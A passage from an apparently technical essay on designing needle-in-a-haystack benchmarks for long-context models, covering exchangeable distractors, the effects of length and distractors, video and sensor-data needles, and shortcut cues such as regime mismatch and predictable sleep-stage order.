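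The base score suggests that missing knowledge is not the main cause of the decline. A model that lacked the knowledge would also fail in a text of 250 tokens, yet GPT-4o scored 99.3% at that length and its score fell 30 points as the text grew. The base score is slightly inflated because it takes the best of three results. For a pair that a model gets right 80% of the time, luck alone could add about 3 points, far too few to explain the decline.

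A model can easily connect the question to the needle when it considers the needle by itself, and the connection becomes hard only when the needle is somewhere in a long text. To check their filtering procedure, Modarressi and colleagues hid each needle in 100 random chunks of text and asked Llama 3.3 70B to find the answer. Given a few worked examples, it succeeded 99.8% of the time. The same model scored 42.7% when it had to read 32,000 tokens at once. Banerjee and colleagues found something similar with a reranker, a model that scores how relevant each passage is to a question. For one-hop questions, it ranked the needle first at every length.

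The effect of length is less clear for two-hop questions. Gemini 3 Flash made at least as many two-hop errors at 10,000 characters as at a million, so length is a poor explanation for them. GLM-5.2 seems to have trouble with both two-hop questions and length, since it missed more than a third of these questions in the shortest text and three quarters in the longest. A single score at a million characters would not have shown this difference between the models.

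Chroma's own needles avoid most of the knowledge problem because they answer their questions outright. Among the essay needles, similarity to the question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. Models did well in short texts even with the less similar needles, and the more similar ones had an advantage mainly in longer texts. This suggests that weaker matches hurt retrieval even when a model needs no outside facts. But Chroma's similarity measure combines meaning with wording, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from shared words.

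Banerjee and colleagues tried to remove the need for outside knowledge by putting it in the haystack. Alongside the needle about the vegan, they added a second one with the fact that brandade is a fish dish. They also asked models to cite the lines they used. Under this prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged 79% on two-hop questions with the second needle, compared with about 49% without it at the six shortest and three longest lengths.

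The gain could come from supplying missing knowledge, but it could also come from a literal match, which the second needle brings back by including "brandade", a word from the question. Both needle templates have a slot for a character's name. If both slots get the same name, a model can search for "brandade" and read the answer from that sentence without finding the one about the vegan.

The citations fit this possibility for some models. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the second needle 88.4% of the time and the first only 54.9%, as expected if it relied on the shared word. Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, citing the first needle 64.6% of the time and the second 21.4%, perhaps because it had learned what brandade is in training.

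In another version, the second needle contradicts common knowledge, for instance by claiming that falafel contains lamb. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the drop to the contradiction, but the contradictory needles also have no slot for a name, so losing that shortcut could explain part of the drop.

Finally, they asked models to write up to three sentences of reasoning before giving an answer and citations. This raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on one-hop questions and 12.3 points on two-hop questions. Reasoning can help a model find the needle as well as draw the inference from it, so a gain on the same haystack does not show that the models had already been finding the needle and failing only at the inference. For example, a model that has written "brandade contains fish" has a better clue for finding a sentence about a vegan than the word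 "brandade" alone provides.

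## Distractors drawn from the same distribution as the needle

A needle can blend into its haystack and share no words with the question, yet still be easy to find because it is the only item of its kind, such as the only passphrase in a book. Designers therefore add distractors of the same kind, so that the model has to use the question to identify the needle.

### The exchangeability rule

Ideally, a reader who has not yet seen the question cannot tell the needle from the distractors. In statistical terms, the needle and the distractors should be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them gives an equally probable haystack. Suppose a haystack $X$ contains $k+1$ such items and the question is about item $J$. Under exchangeability,

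$$P(J = j \mid X) = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

for every item $j$. A model that finds all the needle-like items but ignores the question can only pick one of them blindly, so it is right one time in $k+1$. With no distractors it is right every time, with three it is right 25% of the time, and with seven 12.5%. (This assumes that every item gives a different answer. If two of the four people in a haystack share a hobby, a blind pick does better.)

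The same reasoning gives a rough correction for guessing. Suppose a model uses the question properly in a share $r$ of the samples and picks blindly in the rest. Its accuracy is

$$A = r + \frac{1-r}{k+1}.$$

An accuracy of 70% then means $r$ is 60% with three distractors and about 66% with seven. With no distractors, $A$ is 100% whatever $r$ is, so you can't tell from the test whether the model used the question at all.

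A designer can draw the distractors from the same distribution as the needle by generating all the items in the same way and then choosing one at random to ask about. Writing the needle first and then composing distractors as variations on it is riskier, because the needle will tend to be the item most similar to all the others, and a program could pick it out on that basis alone. The positions of the needle and distractors must also be exchangeable, and in a sensor recording the distractors must fit the background's regime.

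### How three benchmarks build their distractors

RULER, a suite of synthetic tasks from 2024, uses distractors with the same form as the needle in its multi-key retrieval tasks. The generator writes sentences that each assign a value, such as a number, to a key, such as a word. It puts several of these sentences in the text and asks for the value of one key. With four keys, a model that finds these sentences but ignores the key and picks one at random scores 25% on average. In the most extreme versions, these sentences make up the whole haystack, so the needle can't stand out from ordinary prose. Even those versions can be solved by a text search, because the question repeats the key.

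MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) defeats that kind of search. Jain and Velingker describe the haystack as a long conversation in which a user asks a model for essays, poems and other pieces on various topics, and the model under test must reproduce one of them. OpenAI's 2025 version repeats the same request two, four or eight times and asks for one of the resulting pieces, such as the second poem about tapirs. A single language model wrote all the pieces, so style doesn't distinguish the needle from the distractors. A search finds all the matching requests, which differ only in their order. Picking at random among the corresponding pieces is right 50%, 25% or 12.5% of the time. The average score would be somewhat higher, because OpenAI grades an answer by its similarity to the correct text, and two poems about the same animal share some wording.

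LV-Eval, by Yuan and colleagues, builds its distractors from the needle. It gives GPT-4 a question and its answer and asks for two statements close to the original fact. Human annotators then revise any statement that contradicts the original or is too weak to cause confusion. For example, GPT-4 produced "Albert Einstein was an Italian astronomer", which contradicts the true fact about Einstein, so an annotator changed the name to Albert Beverley. Two annotators needed three days to review 557 of these statements. LV-Eval then inserts the statements between sentences at random places in the text.

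The effect varied widely between tasks. On English questions that need one fact, in texts of 16,000 words, confusing facts lowered the score of ChatGLM3-6B-32k from 41.5 to 32.0. On questions that combine several facts, the same model lost only 1.4 points. Weaker models lost less on the one-fact questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that strong models may be more susceptible to confusion, but a score that starts below 10 also has little room to fall.

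The most extreme result comes from LV-Eval's Chinese version of the needle test, where adding confusing facts cut ChatGLM3's score from 91.8% to zero at the shortest length. All 200 samples use the same question and the same fact at different positions, so the collapse may reflect one set of sentences more than distractors in general. Llama 3 8B gave the distractor's answer, David Beckham, every time in Chinese but only 32% of the time in the English counterpart. A model picking at random would sometimes have been right, so the Chinese distractors were more attractive to Llama 3 8B than the needle. Exchangeability usually fails in the other direction, with the needle standing out from the distractors.

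### Changing the distractors but not the length

Adding distractors usually makes a text longer, so a clean experiment has to hold the length constant. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, did this with questions from four public datasets. The needle was a passage containing the answer, and three kinds of material could surround it:

- a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, repeated over and over;
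- random passages from Wikipedia;
- hard distractors, which are Wikipedia passages that the search formula BM25 retrieves for the question but that don't contain the answer.

Every passage was roughly 100 to 150 tokens long, and the passages appeared in random order. The table gives accuracy on 200 questions from the Natural Questions dataset at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Repeated filler only | Random passages only | Filler with 10% hard distractors | Hard distractors only |
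|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 30.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

The first two columns are the most relevant to shortcuts. Among repeated filler, the needle is the only real passage, so a model can find it without using the question. Random passages are off-topic but the same kind of text as the needle. The two weaker models scored about 24 points lower with random passages than with filler, while the strongest scored only 4.5 points lower. The gap between the two Llama models grew from 31.5 points to 52. A benchmark with repetitive filler would therefore have hidden much of the difference between them, though repetition may also make filler easy to ignore for reasons unrelated to the needle.

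Gao and colleagues mainly studied how accuracy falls as the share of hard distractors rises from 0 to 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell 14.5 points over the first 10% and only 10.5 more over the remaining 90%. A loss proportional to the share would have been 2.5 points over the first 10%. The paper's title compares this early loss to a drop of ink in clear water.

Their explanation rests on how attention works. A model assigns each token a score, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum over all tokens, so that the tokens compete for a fixed total. If a share $p$ of the distractor tokens is hard, the needle's share of attention is

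$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c},$$

where $a$ is the total weight that the distractors would have if all were easy, $b$ is their weight if all were hard, and $c$ covers everything else, such as the instructions. Since $b$ is larger than $a$, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. In the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that do most of the retrieving, Gao and colleagues estimate that a hard distractor token weighs about 340 times as much as a filler token. When 10% of the distractors are hard, they account for about 97% of the competition.

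The formula predicts the shape of the decline better than its size. With these weights, the needle's attention would fall by more than 90% when the first tenth of hard distractors is added, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.5% of the questions. The model evidently needs only a small part of the original attention to find most needles.

The word "drop" is also a little misleading at this length, because a text of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 passages, and 10% of them is about 100 hard distractors. At 4,000 tokens, 10% is only about three passages, and adding them didn't lower the same model's accuracy (89.0% without them and 89.5% with them). Filling the short text entirely with hard distractors, about 30 passages, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. About the same number in the long text, a share of 3%, lowered it by 9 points. For this model and dataset, the number of hard distractors seems to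 predict the loss better than their share does. With 200 questions per setting, though, differences of a few points could be noise.

### Biographies and fictional castles

Yang and colleagues varied the number of competitors more directly in LongBioBench by adjusting the probability that a biography in the haystack includes the attribute in question. They also varied the needle's position, while keeping the length and the task fixed. The accuracy of their test model, the million-token version of Qwen2.5 7B, fell sharply as that probability rose.

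The decline was steeper when the model had to calculate the difference between two people's ages than when it had to retrieve a fact from a self-introduction. In the calculation task, the model also did worse when the needle was in the middle of the text. Yang and colleagues conclude that some weaknesses appear only when a task is hard enough. But the model has to retrieve two facts for the calculation instead of one, which alone could make the decline steeper.

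*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of resemblance matters by hiding one correct record among 299 others. The model had to answer questions about characters from popular fiction, such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, and cite the number of the record each answer came from. All versions were about 20,000 tokens long.

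| The 299 distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about unrelated objects | 100% of 51 | 100% of 60 |
| Other kinds of fact from the same fictional world | 100% of 36 | 100% of 60 |
| The same sentence about clearly different characters | 88.9% of 36 | 96.7% of 60 |
| The same sentence about characters with the same surname | 100% of 32 | 98.3% of 60 |

The third row comes closest to exchangeability, because every record says that some character's castle is some place. A model that recognized only the form of the sentence would be right once in 300 tries, so both models did more than that. The models could have known the answer from the novels, but the citation guards against this, and GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time. Its two errors in this row came from extracting the wrong answer from that record.

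Oddly, matching surnames seemed to do less damage than clearly different names. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name still identifies the right record, but a full name does so in the third row as well. Few fictional families have 300 members, so repeated names may have left fewer distinct distractors. Chance could also explain the difference, since Claude made four errors in 36 attempts in one condition and none in 32 in the other. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons and are excluded from the table, and these failures may not have been random. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, rejected 96% of its calls, which leaves too few to interpret.

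### Distractors that a search engine chooses

In many applications, retrieval software chooses the documents in the context, so its mistakes determine the distractors. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Haystack Engineering* with HaystackCraft, a benchmark built on almost seven million English Wikipedia articles and 500 questions. For each question, they put all the articles needed for the answer into the haystack and filled the remaining space with the other articles that the retriever ranked highest.

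At the larger sizes, distractors from a dense retriever, which compares meanings through embeddings, were harder for 11 of the 12 models than those from BM25, which matches words. Combining the two retrievers found more of the needed articles but did not consistently produce harder distractors. When Li and colleagues reranked the results to favour articles well connected by links to the top ones, scores rose by as much as 44%.

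These haystacks are realistic, but the needle and the distractors are not exchangeable, because the main comparison keeps the articles in the retriever's order. A good retriever tends to put the needle near the top, which helps a model that favours early articles. Part of the gain from reranking may therefore come from moving the needle up and not from milder distractors. When Li and colleagues compared the retriever's order with random orders, Gemma 3 and the million-token Qwen2.5 models did increasingly better with the retriever's order as the text grew, while the effect on other models was erratic or negative. The ranked order is the right test for a company choosing a model for its search product, but a designer who wants to know whether a model can recognize the needle by its content should shuffle the articles.

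### Scattered and clustered distractors

Even carefully matched distractors can help a model if they are in the wrong places. In PredicateLongBench, Jain and Velingker asked models to find a run of consecutive words in alphabetical order within a very long list. They added eight distractors of the same length, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. They scattered the distractors through the list in one version and placed them next to the needle in another.

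| Model | Source of the list | No distractors | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Random strings | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | Random strings | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Random strings | 43% | 2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Real documents | 61% | 49% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Real documents | 36% | 36% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Real documents | 6% | 11% | 56% |

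All three models, since overtaken by newer ones, used high reasoning effort and did better with clustered distractors than with none. Jain and Velingker suggest that nine nearly sorted runs together form a distinctive region that a model can find quickly. The distractors then become a shortcut cue themselves, because they reveal roughly where the needle is. A random pick within the region would be right only 11% of the time, so the high scores show that the models could check the candidates once they had found them.

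The near-zero scores with scattered distractors need a different explanation, because picking at random would score 11%. Models could output at most 16,000 tokens, and running out was the most common cause of failure across the benchmark, so the low scores probably reflect unfinished searches more than wrong choices. Scattering also lowered scores much less in real documents, where GPT-5.4's score did not drop.

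### When a distractor is also a correct answer

The more a distractor resembles the needle, the more likely it is to answer the question too, which can make scores too high or too low. If a distractor repeats the correct answer, a model can be right without finding the needle. If the distractor supports a different but equally valid answer, the benchmark will mark that answer wrong.

A second experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues seems to have the latter problem. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 50 others, asked Gemma 3 4B for the code, and varied how many of the 50 were identical to the needle except for the number. This description includes no way to identify the right code, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

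| Near-copies ($k$) | Accuracy in 15 trials | Blind pick, $1/(k+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The results are close to $1/(k+1)$, the accuracy expected from picking at random among the needle and $k$ distractors. Ghaffari and colleagues interpret the steep fall as evidence that a few confusable distractors cause most of the loss in accuracy, but the random-picking curve is also steep at first and flat later, whatever happens inside the model. When they gave the distractors a different label, such as "backup code", that one distinguishing word was enough to make the question answerable, and accuracy was 100% with as many as 100 distractors.

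Several designers filter distractors to avoid ambiguity. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini examine every hard distractor and remove any that contained the answer, including in paraphrase. LV-Eval's annotators looked for contradictions, and Jain and Velingker's generator breaks up any other alphabetically sorted run that arises by chance. These filters are easiest to trust when a program can check them, as it can for alphabetical order. A language model may miss a paraphrase, and the models under test could miss it too. Because an ambiguous question is ambiguous at any length, it also helps to put the needle and a few distractors in a short text and confirm that models answer almost perfectly.

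### Separating distractors from length

Scores may also fall for reasons unrelated to distractors. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that models solved problems less accurately in longer inputs even when they could retrieve the relevant information perfectly. The decline persisted when the filler was whitespace, which contains nothing to confuse with the needle. It also persisted when the experimenters masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the relevant tokens, so competition for attention can't explain the loss in that case.

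But length doesn't hurt every task. In Ghaffari and colleagues' secret-code test, Gemma 3 4B answered correctly every time as the number of generic filler sentences rose from 100 to 400, though the longest text had only about 5,400 tokens. Retrieving one code is much simpler than solving a problem with the retrieved facts, so the two results are compatible.

Text length can't explain differences within the fixed-length experiments. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% to 62%, for example, even though both texts had 128,000 tokens. But length could explain the effect of removing distractors, since removal also shortens the text. Gao and colleagues tested this by shrinking texts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two ways. They started one series with 80% hard distractors and the other with 80% random passages, and in each series they removed only that material.

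Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the text shrank to 47,000 tokens, so most of the benefit came from the shorter text. The series diverged only at the end, when hard distractors made up 3% of one text and 97% of the other. Gao and colleagues also shortened the text while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three curves largely overlapped. A benchmark that reports only one mixture of distractors at several lengths therefore can't show whether length or distractors caused a decline. Its designers also have to vary the distractors at a fixed length, including a version with none.

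## Regime mismatch and same-regime distractors

Suppose a designer seamlessly blends ten seconds of running into a recording of a night's sleep. The running is still obvious, because the wrist swings hard for those ten seconds and barely moves for the rest of the night. This is a regime mismatch, where the needle stands out because it is a different kind of activity from its surroundings.

Smoothing can't remove this cue. TS-Haystack's mean shift changes the needle's average level but not the size of its movements, so a program that computes the variance of each ten-second window would find the running at once. The designer could shrink the movements until they matched the sleeper's, but the needle would no longer be a recording of running.

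TS-Haystack's classifier audit can't detect this cue either, because the audit used only needles that matched the background's activity. Its result would have been the same even if every needle in the benchmark were a period of running inserted into sleep.

### When a segment can be moved

Zumarraga and colleagues do set a condition for inserting a segment at all, which they call local context-independence. Write $x$ for the segment, $c$ for its label and $S$ for the rest of the recording. The condition is

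$$p(x \mid S, c) \approx p(x \mid c).$$

Once you know that a segment shows walking, the surrounding signal adds little information about what the segment's own signal looks like, so you can move the segment to another recording without changing its meaning.

Household appliances come close to meeting the condition, because a kettle draws much the same power whether or not the oven is on. Wrist activity roughly meets it too, since walking looks similar after sitting and after standing.

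Sleep stages don't meet this condition. Sleep runs in cycles from light to deep to REM (the stage with rapid eye movements), and REM episodes lengthen over the night. Inserting a stretch of REM into sustained deep sleep, or a blocked airway typical of sleep into a recording of someone awake, would make no physiological sense. Heart rhythms don't meet the condition either, because doctors interpret an irregular rhythm partly from the neighbouring beats, and guidelines require several seconds of continuous rhythm for a diagnosis. Zumarraga and colleagues argue that smoothing the edges could not repair such an insertion.

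Even the data they insert meets the condition only approximately. They normally take an appliance's needle from the same house as the background, because they assume each physical appliance has its own electrical signature. But they take accelerometer needles from a different person than the background, even though people also differ in how they walk.

More importantly, a needle can meet the condition perfectly and still be a regime mismatch. The probability of finding a particular segment in particular surroundings has two factors:

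$$p(x, c \mid S) = p(c \mid S)\; p(x \mid S, c).$$

The condition concerns only the second factor, which describes what running looks like given that someone runs. The mismatch is in the first factor, because people almost never run in the middle of a night's sleep.

Random pairing of needles and backgrounds makes mismatches common. Sleep and sitting make up more than 70% of the accelerometer data, but six of the ten activities are active, so a randomly picked activity will often be more vigorous than its background. Zumarraga and colleagues accept this because natural pairings would let a model guess an activity from the ones that usually surround it.

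### Fruit in a film

Mismatched needles are easiest to see in video benchmarks. *NeMo* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark VNBench inserts text or still images unrelated to the video, such as a picture of a fruit. A model can find the fruit without following the video. The benchmark MLVU inserts a short clip that may come from a different category of video or have a different shooting style.

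Near-perfect scores on such tests are therefore hard to interpret. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *VideoChat-Flash* that their model of the same name found an image inserted into 10,000 video frames and answered a question about it 99.1% of the time. They consider the test too easy to distinguish good models and worry that similar images and questions may have been in the training data.

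Hu and colleagues address the mismatch by taking the needle and the haystack from the same source. They cut television programmes into short clips and join many of them into a montage lasting from ten seconds to over an hour. The question describes an object or a scene, and the model must give the times when it appears. Because the other clips come from the same source as the needle, they share its shooting style and often its settings and people.

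The table gives the share of needles that a model or person located accurately, averaged over object and scene questions. An answer counts as accurate if its overlap with the needle is at least 70% of the total time the two cover.

| | Under 2.5 minutes | 2.5 to 15 minutes | Over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.0% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.9% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 26.5% | 2.9% |
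| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.7% | 11.2% | 0.4% |

The matching clips are only one possible reason that these scores, from models that are now old, are far below 99%. The average needle lasts 3.3 seconds, so an answer that cuts off one second fails. GPT-4o also received at most 160 frames per video, or one every 11 seconds in a half-hour montage, so most needles would fall between frames. Hu and colleagues report no version that replaces the matching clips with foreign ones, which would have isolated the effect of the mismatch.

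They checked whether a model could see the joins by asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B how many clips each medium-length montage contained. It never gave the right number. This is weak evidence, because a five-minute montage of three-second clips has about 100 clips, and a model could see every join and still miscount. A better argument is that even if a model sees the joins, they don't help it find the needle, because every clip in the montage has one at each end.

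The type of object probably remains a cue, because Hu and colleagues avoid ambiguous questions by using only surrounding clips whose automatic labels don't include the target object. If the question is about a red car with a dented door, the montage should contain no other cars, so a model that looks for any car will find the needle without checking the colour or the dent.

Li and colleagues instead leave the needle foreign but add other foreign images. They scatter a chain of still images through the video, each with a written clue to the next, and give the model the starting point. The last image is the needle. They also insert several false chains. All the images come from the same collection of captioned photographs, so the model can no longer identify the needle just by finding a still image.

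In this version, VideoChat-Flash found the right needle only 31.3% of the time, and found it and answered the question 25.4% of the time. The images still stand out from the video, so a model can ignore the video and consider only the images, but it then has to follow the clues to choose among them. Much of the drop from 99.1% may come from having to follow clues, which the simpler test didn't require. A test with several unrelated images and no clues would measure the effect of the decoys alone.

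### What TS-Haystack inserts

Distractors that resemble the needle are effective when the question specifies what to look for. Anomaly questions don't specify a target, so their distractors must resemble the background instead. TS-Haystack uses both kinds.

Zumarraga and colleagues divide the ten accelerometer activities into two regimes. Sleep, sitting, standing and travelling in a vehicle are sedentary. Walking, cycling, sports, manual work, household chores and mixed activity are active. They then build the yes/no samples as follows:

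| Question | Inserted when the answer is "yes" | Inserted when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is there manual work in this recording? | Manual work, among other activities from its regime | Other activities from the same regime, but no manual work |
| Is there an anomaly in this recording? | One bout from the opposite regime to the background, plus same-regime distractors | Same-regime distractors only |

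For the first question, Existence, the generator inserts several activities from one regime, then picks either one of them or one it left out as the subject of the question. The recordings are therefore of the same kind whichever answer is correct. A model that detects a burst of activity, or even every seam, still has to identify the activities.

For Anomaly Detection, the background comes entirely from one regime. Without distractors, only the "yes" recordings would contain an insertion, so a model could answer by detecting the seams around it. Same-regime distractors put insertions in the "no" recordings too. A sedentary "no" recording might be an hour of sitting with a few inserted seconds of standing, while its "yes" counterpart would also contain a few seconds of sport.

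The distractors may leave a weaker version of the cue. The first version of the paper, which covered only accelerometer data, used the same regimes and construction, with one to three distractors per sample. Zumarraga and colleagues don't say whether they give the "no" recordings an extra distractor to make up for the missing anomaly. If they don't add one, and samples are equally likely to have one, two or three distractors, the "no" recordings have one to three insertions and the "yes" recordings have two to four. A program that counts insertions could then answer "no" when there is one, answer "yes" when there are four, guess otherwise, and be right 67% of the time. Adding one more distractor to every "no" recording would remove this cue.

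### Which part of the mismatch is a shortcut

In Anomaly Detection, the mismatch is legitimate evidence. The presence of a seam and the number of insertions are shortcuts, because they result from how the designers built the sample, not from what the person was doing.

Changes in the strength of movement are harder to classify. Active bouts usually involve more movement than sedentary ones, so a program that measures variance could often spot the anomaly without recognizing any activity. Zumarraga and colleagues describe the task as contextual reasoning, in which the model has to identify activity that doesn't fit the background's regime, so variance is a shortcut here. It would be a valid method if the benchmark claimed only to test the detection of unusual movement.

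The two methods give different answers when the change in movement does not match the change in regime. A burst of sport during an hour of housework changes movement a lot, but both activities belong to the active regime, so the correct answer is "no". A model that relies on variance would tend to answer "yes". Random distractors will produce some of these cases, and scoring them separately would show which method a model uses.

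The distractors also make the definition of an anomaly rather strange. Ten seconds of travelling in a vehicle during a night's sleep is not an anomaly in this benchmark, because both activities are sedentary. In one worked example, 13.5 seconds of sitting against an active background is an anomaly, although people doing housework often keep their wrists still for that long. GPT-5.4 answered every accelerometer question of this kind correctly when it had the true labels, so the rule can be applied. But a model that reads the signal well could lose points if it uses the ordinary meaning of "anomaly".

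### A closed shortcut or a hard task

The systems that had to read the signal did little better than guessing, which would score 50%:

| Recording length | ChatTS | ITFormer | Flamingo | ARTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 47% | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| 15 minutes | Out of memory | 51% | 53% | 63% |
| 1 hour | Out of memory | 47% | 53% | 51% |
| 2 hours | Out of memory | 46% | 56% | 52% |

With 150 test samples per length, a model that guesses will usually score between 42% and 58%. Only ARTS at 15 minutes is outside that range.

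These scores don't show that the distractors closed the shortcut, because a model that can't detect insertions would score 50% with or without them. Removing the distractors would test this, since any insertion would then mean "yes". If scores rose well above 50%, the models could detect insertions and the distractors had been preventing them from using the shortcut. If scores stayed at 50%, the distractors weren't needed, at least for these models. Zumarraga and colleagues report no such run.

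The low scores probably reflect a hard task more than a successful control. These models also failed at Counting, which had no distractors and only required finding the insertions. In the first version of the paper, two models scored between 45% and 55% on anomaly detection even in recordings of 2.56 seconds. Length can't explain that failure, but each anomaly lasted less than 0.4 seconds (3–15% of the recording), which is hardly enough to tell sitting from household chores.

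The same kind of model can do better on a different signal. On the heart recordings, where the anomalies are naturally occurring abnormal heartbeats, Flamingo scored 72% at 100 seconds and 80% at 15 minutes. Those recordings have no insertions, though, and the surrounding rhythm may help predict the abnormal beat.

ARTS seems to fail because of false alarms. Its classifier correctly labels about 71% of 10-second windows of accelerometer data, and a sitting window mislabeled as walking looks just like a short anomaly in the timeline. If only 1% of windows get a label from the wrong regime, and these errors are independent, a recording of $n$ windows without an anomaly has a $0.99^n$ chance of having no false alarms. That chance is 90% for 100 seconds, 40% for 15 minutes, 3% for an hour and less than 0.1% for two hours. This would explain why ARTS drops to chance in the longer recordings. In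 the shortest ones, false alarms are rarer, but many anomalies may be shorter than a single window.

ARTS's scores on Existence fit this explanation. They rose from 59% at 100 seconds to 67% at two hours, even though that task also has distractors. When the question names an activity, false detections of the other nine don't affect the answer.

### Anomalies in household power

In the household-power data, Zumarraga and colleagues create anomalies by altering a real appliance's consumption. They either cut a long cycle short, as if someone had stopped the dishwasher midway, or make a peak 1.5 to 2.5 times as high, up to a limit of 3.5 kilowatts. The "no" recordings get a normal bout, so the presence of an inserted appliance doesn't reveal the answer.

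ChatTime scored 77%, 75% and 70% on recordings of 15 minutes, one hour and two hours, and ran out of memory on longer ones. Every other system scored between 45% and 59%. GPT-5.4 scored only 79%, 83% and 77% at the same three lengths when given the true labels, so ChatTime came close to it using the raw signal.

ChatTime may have learned to recognize altered appliances, but it could also have used either of two easier cues created by the way the anomalies were constructed. The first comes from the 3.5-kilowatt limit. The average kettle bout peaks at 3.1 kilowatts and the average oven bout at 2.4, so even the smallest increase takes both past the limit. Many of the anomalous peaks will therefore have nearly the same height, and a model can learn to recognize that height without knowing what is normal for each appliance.

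The second route is the choice of appliance. The altered bouts never come from fridges, but the normal ones are "randomly drawn". Fridges and fridge-freezers account for 77% of bouts in the data, so if the generator gives every bout an equal chance, about three quarters of the "no" recordings get a fridge cycle and none of the "yes" recordings do. In a background with no other appliances running, a model could then score about 88% by answering "yes" whenever the recording contained something that draws more power than a fridge. Longer recordings contain more ordinary appliance use, which would weaken this cue, and ChatTime's scores do fall with length. Drawing the normal bouts from the same mix of appliances as the altered ones would remove the cue.

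## Predictable transitions in natural data

Zumarraga and colleagues use unmodified recordings for sleep and heart rhythms. These recordings have no seams, but the states in them still follow their natural order. A model that has learned the usual order can predict a state from its neighbour without finding either one in the signal.

### The order of a night's sleep

Sleep specialists divide sleep into REM and three other stages: N1 (the lightest), N2 and N3 (the deepest). Yetton, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual order in *Quantifying sleep architecture dynamics and individual differences*. A sleeper passes from wakefulness into N1, then repeats a cycle of N2, N3, N2 and REM.

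Real nights deviate from this order, but some transitions are almost certain. In *The effects of exercise on dynamic sleep morphology*, Kishi, Togo and colleagues (2013) counted sleep-stage transitions in 16 healthy women. When the women left N3, they went to N2 96.5% of the time, and they almost always entered N3 from N2. The answer to "What came just before deep sleep?" is therefore N2 in nearly every recording.

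Yetton and colleagues tested how predictable the whole sequence of sleep stages is, using 3,202 nights from 14 databases. Their statistical model predicted the next stage from the preceding stages and a few facts such as the sleeper's age, without using the sleep signal. It was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the gain came from the stage directly before, while time of day, age and sex added very little. The researchers had merged bouts of the same stage when a minute or less of another stage separated them, which probably made the sequences more regular than the raw labels.

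### What a model can score without the recording

TS-Haystack's Antecedent task asks what came immediately before a named state. Let $P(j)$ be the share of questions that name state $j$, and $P(i \mid j)$ the share of those questions whose correct answer is $i$. A predictor that never sees the recording does best by always giving the most common predecessor of the named state. Its expected score is

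$$S = \sum_j P(j)\,\max_i P(i \mid j).$$

Suppose an invented set of recordings has three states and 100 transitions, with one question about each:

| Stage just before | Transitions into light sleep | Transitions into deep sleep | Transitions into REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sleep | – | 25 | 20 |
| Deep sleep | 25 | – | 5 |
| REM | 20 | 5 | – |
| Total | 45 | 30 | 25 |

The best guess is "deep sleep" when the question names light sleep, and "light sleep" otherwise. The score is

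$$S = 0.45\cdot\frac{25}{45} + 0.30\cdot\frac{25}{30} + 0.25\cdot\frac{20}{25} = 0.70.$$

Uniform guessing among the three labels would score 33%, and always answering "light sleep" would score 45%. The remaining 25 points come from knowing which stage tends to precede which. Naming each stage equally often wouldn't help the designer, because the score would then be 73%.

The same calculation for real sleep needs one more step. Kishi and colleagues give the probability $p_{ij}$ that stage $j$ follows stage $i$, while the formula needs the reverse. If $n_i$ is the share of all bouts that are in stage $i$, Bayes' rule gives

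$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{n_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_k n_k\,p_{kj}}.$$

Reversing the direction of prediction can change the best guess. N2 follows 96.5% of N3 bouts and 59.3% of N1 bouts, but N1 is the better guess for the stage before N2 because N1 bouts are almost three times as common.

The shares $n_i$ can be calculated from the transition table if the pattern stays steady through the night, which is only roughly true. On that assumption, the content-blind score for these women is about 57% if stages appear in questions as often as they occur, and 62% if each stage appears equally often. A model could score about three times the 20% expected from uniform guessing without using the recording.

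### The Antecedent scores

The table compares sleep recordings, which keep their natural order, with accelerometer recordings, into which Zumarraga and colleagues insert two randomly paired bouts. The last column gives GPT-5.4's score when it answered from the true labels.

| Recording | Length | ITFormer | Flamingo | ARTS | Uniform guessing | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 15 minutes | 75% | 75% | 60% | 20% | 89% |
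| Sleep | 1 hour | 75% | 73% | 53% | 20% | 91% |
| Sleep | 2 hours | 69% | 73% | 49% | 20% | 89% |
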